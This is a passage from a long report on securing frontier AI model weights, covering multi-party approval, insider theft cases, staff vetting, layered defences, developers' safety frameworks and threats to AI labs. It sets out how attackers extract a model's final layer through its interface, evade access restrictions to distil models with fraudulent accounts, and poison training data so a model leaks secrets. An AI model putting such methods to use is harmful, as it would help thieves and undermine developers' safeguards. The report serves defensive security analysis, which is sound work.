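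|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 0.026% | 0.018% |
| 4 | 0.0005% | 0.27% |
| 5 | Under 0.00001% | 2.6% |

Requiring several approvals gives little protection if someone can bypass the rule. If one administrator can export weights without the custodians, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker controls that administrator, the total risk is 1 − 0.99974 × 0.99, or about 1 per cent, roughly 40 times as high as before. Requiring four or five approvals would hardly change this, so money is better spent on removing the bypass than on adding custodians.

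A shared weakness has the same effect as an administrator. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one flaw lets an attacker into every custodian's laptop, the risk is again about 1 per cent. The Ronin cryptocurrency network required five of nine signing keys for a transfer. In March 2022 thieves stole about $620 million from it, and its operators noticed six days later. The thieves had broken into one company, Sky Mavis, which held four of the keys. They got the fifth signature because another organisation had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period and nobody had withdrawn that permission.

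### Changing the approval system

Anyone who can edit the program that counts approvals can turn off the approval requirement. At SL3, RAND therefore requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them. Its examples of bypasses include a button that forces a change through and direct access to the files without the usual tools. The same two-person rule has to cover changes to the list of approvers, the number of approvals required, the logs and the system that installs updates, since a change to any of these can also defeat the approval requirement.

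An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers could still propose a malicious change at night and approve it minutes later. At SL4, RAND recommends a delay (for example, at least 24 hours) between proposing a change to the code that handles access to the weights and putting it into effect, so that other people can see and block it.

Reviewers also miss flaws. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none of them found all seven. A malicious change would probably be harder to spot, because its author would be trying to hide it. The approval program should therefore be short and change rarely.

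In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in the largest known theft of cryptocurrency, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. Transfers from the wallet required several people's signatures, but the hackers had altered the signing software at Bybit's supplier. The signers saw a routine transfer on their screens while their devices approved an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers obtained genuine signatures without stealing any keys. A weight export is vulnerable to the same attack unless the approvers can read the destination and number of copies on a device that the export system does not control.

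### Approvers who sign without checking

A quorum also fails if the approvers do not look at what they are approving. The best evidence comes from other fields. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check many of these doses, but among those doses, errors were no less common with the check than without it. In most checks, the first nurse had told the second what the answer should be. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, errors were less common.

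Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared people working alone and in pairs on a simulated flight with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The pairs followed its mistakes as often as the individuals did. Neither study involved a saboteur, so they don't provide a miss rate for weight exports. Both suggest that a second person adds much less protection than the arithmetic implies if that person relies on the first, as the crews handling nuclear missiles at Minot did.

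One refusal should stop an export until someone has investigated, although this lets a single stubborn or dishonest custodian hold it up. Suppose each approver independently overlooks half of all fraudulent requests. If three named people must all approve, 12.5 per cent of those requests get through. If the requester can ask all seven custodians and needs approval from any three, 77 per cent get through, because refusals do not count. If each approver overlooks only a tenth, the figures are 0.1 and 2.6 per cent.

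A developer can measure how often approvers wrongly accept a request by sending them fake ones that they ought to refuse. RAND recommends related tests, including tests by outsiders with employee credentials at SL3 and occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4. Keeping exports rare also helps, because someone who handles three requests a month has time to read them.

### Insiders at Google and elsewhere

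In the best-documented theft by an insider at an AI developer, Linwei Ding took files describing Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but no model weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports more than 1,000 files, based on the expanded indictment of 2025, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500.

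Ding was meanwhile negotiating with one Chinese company and founding another. According to prosecutors, while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his badge at Google's office to make it look as if he was at work. A two-person rule enforced only by badge scans at the door would have the same weakness, because one person can carry two badges.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said the evidence showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended this, but upheld the trade-secret counts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to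 one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and that on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding.

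RAND suggests warning employees that the company will prosecute them, but sentences like Ding's may not frighten many people. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car programme, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020 for stealing a trade secret. The Justice Department said he had downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

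Senior staff can be dishonest too, which is a problem for a rule that relies on an executive's approval. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes how Peter Williams, the general manager of an American defence contractor, sold a Russian broker software exploits that were meant only for the United States and its allies. TechCrunch, citing court papers, reported that Williams had full access to the company's secure network and took the exploits out on a portable drive. When the company learned of a leak, it put him in charge of the investigation. An executive should therefore be one of several approvers, and junior approvers must be able to refuse an executive's request without risking their jobs.

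RAND's list of recruitment methods shows which insiders a quorum can stop. Bribing three people is harder than bribing one, and each attempt gives someone a chance to report it. Extortion, which often starts with a small favour that the attacker then uses as a threat, also has to work on several people. But an attacker can deceive approvers into believing the export is legitimate. A state can also train people before they apply for jobs and place more than one of them in the same company over the years.

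The hardest case is pressure on the company itself. An investor may push for a partnership that includes access to the weights, or executives may agree to a secret arrangement with a government. The approvals are then genuine, so requiring several employees to approve offers little protection. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes vetting investors. Another remedy, suggested by IANA's use of outside volunteers, is to include an approver who does not work for the company.

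Anthropic has acknowledged that insiders are hard to stop. In May 2025 it revised its safety policy so that its ASL-3 standard no longer had to withstand "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request additional access. Two-party control still makes theft by these employees harder, but Anthropic did not promise that the control would prevent it.

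### How few people are enough

RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers should cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The main argument for doing so is that the risk of theft grows with the number of people. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of stealing the weights or letting a thief in, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent with 20 people, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. The 0.1 per cent is illustrative, but at any such rate a large group will eventually include a thief. A company can also supervise and train 20 people much more thoroughly than 1,000.

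Those who oppose deep cuts can point out that the chance of each person being compromised rises, because a state that has identified the 20 people who matter can concentrate on them and their families. If this raises the chance to 1 per cent each, the risk that at least one of the 20 is compromised is 18 per cent, which is higher than for 100 people at the original rate. A quorum reduces this danger, because controlling one person is no longer enough.

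Sharply restricting access to model weights slows down work, including interpretability research, much of which is meant to make models safer. If only a few people can approve requests, researchers have to wait for them, and tired approvers are the most likely to sign requests without reading them.

RAND's solution is to separate using the weights from reading them. Many researchers can fine-tune a model through an interface that accepts data and returns results but never the weights, so they do not count towards the limits. The dispute is then mainly about the limits of 50 and 100 on people who can run their own code. The limit of 20 on copying seems much easier to justify, since few people need to copy a whole model and most of them rarely need to.

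### Vetting and the five personnel tiers

A small group is only safer if its members are trustworthy. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It also calls for staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that colleagues had noticed something before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, but apparently not in the rest.

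Thiergart and colleagues go further and sort staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what they can reach. Requirements rise with each tier:

| | Lowest tier | Highest tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and with referees |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems |
| Obligations | An ordinary non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after they leave |

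Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even they have to work in pairs. This rule, called two-person integrity, means that two people are present when an action happens. Critical operations on protected models also need dual authorisation, which means that two people have to agree to the action.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a top-priority state operation. The SL5 Task Force (2026) draft, updated on 4 June, describes vetting for the top tiers as still under research. The task force is developing two options. A laboratory could use the SenL tiers on its own, ideally with information from the government, or it could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and clears staff. The task force expects the second option to give the strongest assurance, though the partnership may require new laws.

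Government vetting has a mixed record. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen both passed it, yet Montes spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and Hanssen did grave damage as a Russian spy at the FBI.

Screening also flags many innocent people, because spies are rare. The US National Research Council (2003) worked through an example with lie detectors, assuming a more accurate test than it thought realistic. In a workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. Other checks have different error rates, but with spies this rare, any check that flags even 1 per cent of honest staff will produce mostly false alarms. An employee who loses access this way may never learn the reason or get a chance to respond, so a fair system needs an appeal to someone other than the original investigator.

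Vetting is intrusive as well. It can cover an employee's debts, relationships and foreign relatives, and continuous monitoring may pick up private messages along with suspicious ones. Supporters reply that people in banks and nuclear plants accept similar checks, and that an employee who objects can work on something else. Such vetting is easier to defend for 20 people who can copy the weights than for a whole research department.

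Nationality is the most sensitive issue. American law generally forbids private employers to discriminate by national origin, yet foreign relatives are a standard concern in security clearances because a foreign government can threaten them. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, partly because it was seen as treating people of Chinese descent unfairly. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a laboratory that relied on them might have to deny many of its best researchers access to the weights.

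## What the measures stop together, and what gets around them

A developer has to combine measures, because vetting staff doesn't protect against a hacker who has no contact with them, and an air gap doesn't stop a dishonest employee who works inside it. The table shows which measures are most effective against each kind of attack, assuming the developer has installed them properly.

| Attack | Measures that do most against it | How it could still succeed |
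|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Air gap; output-rate limit; confidential computing | Malware on a drive that staff carry in; a model that serves the public has no air gap |
| Stolen credentials | Multi-party authorisation; attestation, which checks the machine as well as the account | One flaw opens several approvers' accounts |
| A single insider | Multi-party authorisation; output-rate limit; searches at the door | The insider is an administrator who can change the rules or the logs |
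| Colluding insiders | Output-rate limit in hardware; few people with access | The group is large enough to approve an export |
| Compromised suppliers | Two devices in series from different manufacturers; output-rate limit; tests of delivered chips | A backdoor in a part that only one company makes |
| Physical seizure | Encrypted storage, with keys in an HSM that erases them; armed guards | The intruders reach running machines, which hold readable weights |
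| State coercion | Key custodians outside the company, or in several countries | The approvals are genuine but given under pressure |

The output-rate limit appears in four rows because it works no matter who is copying the weights or how they got in. But it covers only network connections, so a thief who carries the weights out on a drive avoids it. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, since each category can be a separate path to the weights.

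These measures are weakest against coercion. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND expects companies to have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. At SL4, it recommends that staff know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official seems to be involved in improper access. That helps against a corrupt executive, but not against a government applying the pressure itself. Custodians in several countries would be harder to coerce together, but they can protect only encrypted copies.

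### Two, four and eight layers

RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises with how many zero-days and other surprises the attackers are likely to have. An OC3 group may occasionally have one, while an OC5 operation can produce them quickly, so the defence has to survive several failures at once.

RAND doesn't list which measures count as layers, and some obvious candidates may not qualify as separate ones. For example, if one administrator controls both the key service and the list of approved programs, a single stolen account defeats both encrypted storage and attestation.

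A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of *n* layers fails against a given attack with probability *p*, and a shared weakness defeats all of them at once with probability *s*. Then:

**chance that the attack succeeds = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ**

The table assumes that each layer fails half the time.

| Layers | Fully independent | Shared weakness defeats all of them 10% of the time |
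|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 32.5% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 10.4% |

If the layers are independent, going from four to eight makes a successful attack 16 times less likely. If they have a 10 per cent shared weakness, doing so reduces the risk by only a third. Four layers with a 5 per cent shared weakness would let through 10.9 per cent of attacks, almost as few as eight layers with a 10 per cent shared weakness. As with a quorum of approvers, removing a shared weakness soon helps more than adding layers.

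Likely shared weaknesses include a single login system for every layer and a common supplier, for instance if the same manufacturer's firmware runs in the firewalls, encryption devices and servers. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain people in operations or legal departments reach all the encryption keys in an emergency. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many defences at once, and some of the people who have it know little about security.

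The breach of the password manager LastPass shows how an attacker can use one such person. According to RAND, it began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which the vendor had patched more than two years earlier. The attackers installed a program that recorded keystrokes, and used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material.

RAND wants reviewers to test each layer separately and to count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This finds weak layers but may miss a weakness that several layers share. To find shared weaknesses, testers would have to start with a compromised administrator or supplier and see how many layers fail as a result.

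The calculation also assumes that an attacker who fails has to start again from outside. If nobody notices the failure, the attacker can stay inside the layers already beaten and keep trying the next one. At even odds, each layer then takes two tries on average, so all eight take 16. If every failure meant starting over, the attacker would need an average of 256 runs. Most of the benefit of extra layers therefore depends on detection. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, although many of its experts consider honeypots ineffective.

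Nobody has measured how often real layers fail against a state attacker, so the figure of one half in this example is only an illustration. The example is useful for comparing designs, but it cannot show that a particular laboratory is safe.

### Whether a leading state can be kept out

Past breaches give some support to the RAND experts who thought SL3 was enough against any attacker. Many of the breaches RAND lists, including some by states, began with phishing, reused passwords, unpatched software or a forgotten copy. A state has little reason to use a rare exploit when a stolen password would work. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-built security foundations are important, and these remove most of these ways in.

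But a state that finds the easy routes closed can use harder ones. RAND points out that states build attack tools once and use them many times, so each further attack costs much less. It is therefore misleading to assess the threat from states as security staff often do, by comparing the estimated cost of an attack (for example, $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser) with the value of the target. States may also know methods that nobody outside has discovered. Academic cryptographers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s. It later emerged that IBM had found it by 1974 and that the NSA already knew of it. The NSA used its knowledge to strengthen an American encryption standard but kept the method secret.

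Heavily defended organisations, including several American intelligence agencies, have also lost secrets, which counts against the most confident view of SL3. It doesn't prove the opposite view, that nothing seriously hinders an OC5 operation, because these agencies had often neglected basic measures, as the CIA had before the theft of its hacking tools.

In an online argument between two people who follow AI security, one wanted laboratories to reach SL5 before AI speeds up their research tenfold. By SL5 he meant security that would give a top-priority Chinese effort an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that nothing short of never creating the model would achieve even 80 per cent. He thought RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques. He also expected companies to reject the isolation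 and supply-chain rules, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

The first then explained that "top priority" meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, following RAND's definition of OC5, not one of the three main goals of the Chinese state. The sceptic accepted that this was a somewhat weaker attacker, but still thought it unreasonable to expect a file in use to stay safe for two years. He would rather prepare for what happens after a theft. He doubted companies would do this either, because they would have to admit their defences will probably fail.

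Neither side offered enough evidence to calculate a probability. The sceptic's case is strongest for a model that answers the public, because its weights are readable on many connected machines. It is weaker for the isolated facilities that RAND and the SL5 Task Force have since proposed, where a model could still be used, but not by most of its customers. His prediction about weak substitutes is easier to check, and Y-12's broken camera is a reason to take it seriously.

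Even the optimistic figure leaves considerable risk if several companies hold similar models, because a state that wants a frontier model from any company needs to steal only one. If three companies each have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding out for two years, and their chances are independent, the probability that all three hold out is only 51 to 73 per cent.

### Recovering weights through the interface

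An attacker may also be able to work out some of a model's weights by asking it questions, without breaking into anything. In this technique, called model extraction, the attacker treats each answer as an equation whose unknowns are the weights.

For a very simple model, the equations are easy to solve. Suppose a model estimates a price from three numbers:

**price = a × x + b × y + c × z + d**

The linear model *ax + by + cz + d* has four weights, and four queries are enough to find them all. Setting every input to zero gives *d*, setting *x* to 1 and the others to zero gives *a + d*, and so on. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted slightly more complicated models from commercial services, including Amazon's.

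Larger networks are much harder to recover because their layers apply nonlinear functions between multiplications, so the equations can't be solved directly. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov still recovered a small network of 100,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. A frontier model may have 10 million times as many weights and a far more complicated structure.

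The best-known result on a commercial language model, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024), concerns only the model's last layer. This layer multiplies a fairly short list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a large table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 50,000 scores, but if the hidden state has 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. The researchers collected scores from many prompts, which let them count those ways and then reconstruct the table, apart from a change of coordinates.

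OpenAI's interface returned only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of a chosen token. The researchers used this to push one token after another into the visible list and calculate its original score. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

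The table is a small part of a large model. With a hidden state of 16,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it would contain 3.2 billion weights, about 0.3 per cent of a trillion-weight model. Anyone who obtains the table learns the model's width, which is a trade secret, but can't run the model with the table alone.

RAND's experts disagreed widely on whether an attacker could extract a whole model in this way, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. The amount of data needed is not a sufficient barrier. At 17 bits a token, an attacker would need at least 235 billion tokens of text to determine a half-terabyte file. At 100 tokens a second, which RAND gives as a possible limit for one account, that would take 75 years, but 20,000 accounts could collect it in a day and a half. The inner layers are protected because nobody has published a way to solve for them.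 If someone found one, limits on accounts and the interface restrictions proposed for the secure weight module would make it harder to use.

### Copying abilities by distillation

A competitor usually wants what a model can do, and stealing the exact weights is only one way to get it. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially valuable because they show each step towards the result.

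DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model gives an idea of how well distillation works. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into smaller open models, using 800,000 examples. A 32-billion-weight model trained on them solved 72.6 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The same small model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it directly by trial and reward. Distillation can therefore transfer a lot of narrow ability with modest data, although a mathematics test is weak evidence of how well it transfers R1's other abilities.

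Accusations of unauthorised distillation became public in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account that month. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

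| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The average account held fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could exceed. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The companies bought access through resellers, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's prompts with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected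 nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

At 1,000 tokens an answer, the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the minimum needed to determine the contents of a half-terabyte file. But the number of exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own distillation.

In June, Anthropic said in a letter seen by Reuters that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it knew of. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports an 8 September advisory from the National Security Agency and others, and says Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began in July. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to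 Moonshot.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. Moonshot has since denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Chen and Zhang (2026) when they published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese government has also rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI.

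Outsiders cannot check most of this, because no developer has published its server logs or account records. Anthropic traced some accounts to named researchers and says that other companies saw the same actors, which would be strong evidence if it were public. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports American export controls on chips. It argues that distillation explains a significant part of China's apparent progress, but as EconoTimes points out, the disclosed figures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese models.

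Guarding the weight file does not prevent distillation, so developers have to detect suspicious customers, hide the model's reasoning or keep the model away from the public, as the SL5 standard does. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its newer safeguards had reduced the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. These are the company's own figures and cover only the campaigns it detects.

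Blocking distillers at one company may also push them to another. IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. Nobody has verified this publicly. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how distillers can also get around the controls by buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. The developer then sees only ordinary use.

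### Stealing the know-how

A thief could instead take the methods that produced the model. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scheme to these "algorithmic insights", which include model designs, training techniques and ways of running a finished model efficiently. They drew on published sources and consulted 20 experts.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, most of which also apply to weights. They added six for insights:

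- getting staff to reveal ideas in conversation
- recruiting or questioning former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away.

An output-rate limit does not help against most of these attacks. The experts judged several methods feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including using exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. They considered human sources the most serious threat. AI tools create a newer threat, since a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show an employee secrets from another team.

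The main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second of five levels, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments, each with its own list of authorised people, and the fourth separates them cryptographically. At the fifth, nobody may work remotely or in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and may be housed on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules could slow the work they protect. The experts agreed that the rules had serious drawbacks but differed on when they were justified.

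Stolen weights give a thief a single model that can be used at once, while a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief trains, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a year's worth of secret methods is equivalent to about 2.8 times as many chips. Those methods could be worth more than soon-outdated weights to a rival that has data and engineers but is short of chips, though a criminal group could do little with them except sell them.

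Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2. That would be reasonable for a company that mainly fears misuse of a particular model, but a poor choice against a state that wants to build its own model.

### The value of the lead over open models

Open models limit the value of either kind of theft. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Both estimates predate Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be different now.

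The two-year standard in the argument over state attackers looks too demanding for most models when the gap is only a few months. Suppose the sceptic is right, and a state has an even chance of stealing the weights within two years. If the risk is constant over time, the chance within the first six months is only about 16 per cent.

A locked file is more valuable than the average gap suggests. The gap is measured from the day a developer releases its model, but a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. If internal testing lasted four months and the gap after release was three, the thief would be seven months ahead of open models. A thief who stayed inside the network could keep that lead by taking each new model.

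The gap in one dangerous skill can also be larger than the average gap across many tests. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a few months of exclusive use could let defenders repair the most important systems before others get the same ability, but a theft in the first week would remove that opportunity.

The gap between open and closed models may depend partly on distillation. If open models are close behind because their makers learn from closed ones, better defences against distillation would widen the gap and make the closed models' weights more worth stealing. A developer that blocks distillation should therefore expect more attempts to steal its weights.

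## What developers, standards and laws require, and what it costs

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to install these defences. The leading companies write and publish their own safety frameworks, in which they specify which abilities would make a model need stronger protection and what that protection would be. They change these frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023. The table compares it with frameworks that four other developers published in 2025.

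| Developer | Attackers it plans to stop | What it leaves out or open | Who decides and who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Most attackers | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer"; outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No named class; a list of controls for models of "High" capability | The security standard for the next level, "Critical" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; outside security audits |
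| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it | The levels are recommendations | Internal committees |
| Meta (February 2025) | No named class | For the most dangerous models, anything technically infeasible or commercially impractical | Company leaders |
| xAI (August 2025) | A motivated attacker without state backing | States | Staff responsible for each risk |

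None of the five commits to stopping a top-priority state operation (OC5). Google DeepMind's SL4 would protect against ordinary state operations, but only for models that can automate AI research.

xAI promises to secure its weights against a named class of attacker. This can be tested in principle by hiring a team to imitate those attackers and try to steal the weights, but outsiders cannot verify the promise unless xAI publishes the results. A list of controls like OpenAI's is easier to audit, but does not show which attackers the controls would stop.

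### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other contains what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In the July version, the parts most relevant to weights are these:

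| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse | Security roughly at SL4 |
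| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and protection against insiders with the most access, including the chief executive |

Anthropic recommends SL4 for the two more dangerous kinds of model but does not commit to reaching it. It describes this as a collective-action problem because, if a careful company pauses to improve its protections while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

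Anthropic's explanation of its policy rewrite, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. But the level that RAND said in 2024 nobody could yet reach was SL5, its highest security level. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason not to promise SL4.

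Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that meet its threshold for automated research. If it has such a model or will soon have one, and it is clear that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In that case it would "strongly consider" a pause.

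The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether the argument is good. The policy does provide for some outside checks. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine the report if it covers a model that meets the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from it that the public could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also demand a review. A separate annual audit checks whether the company followed its own procedures. None of these reviews requires an outsider to test the company's security by trying to steal the weights.

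Anthropic introduced the exclusion of insiders in May 2025. It reasoned that ASL-3 is mainly meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly change the risk. This holds for a thief who keeps the weights private, but an employee who published them would give everyone an unguarded model, and nobody could fix that the way a developer can fix a jailbreak.

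### Anthropic's security goals

Anthropic keeps its more detailed plans in a separate roadmap of public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. The main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this work, because it is building more of its own.

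Another project tests how researchers could work under extreme security, including an air gap. In May, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on general improvements instead. It also said that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused as much on physical security. It now plans to put some inference systems, which answer queries, into isolated environments "in the near future". This is a smaller step than isolating research, because inference needs far less flexibility.

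A second project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one harmless fault. These checks are meant to detect tampering rather than theft, although Rinberg's work on hidden data suggests that similar methods can also slow theft.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the examples it gives do not include the general hardening due in July. The models that most need protection could therefore arrive months before that hardening is finished.

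### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's 2025 framework classes the most dangerous models as Critical. If a model reaches that level, or OpenAI expects it to, development must stop until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Under the framework, OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the Critical level and which controls are adequate. The framework does not set the security standard for a Critical model in advance.

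### Standards for SL3 and SL5

A shared standard would make such promises easier to compare. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, expands one level of the 2024 scheme into 262 controls. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for developers to introduce gradually within six to twelve months.

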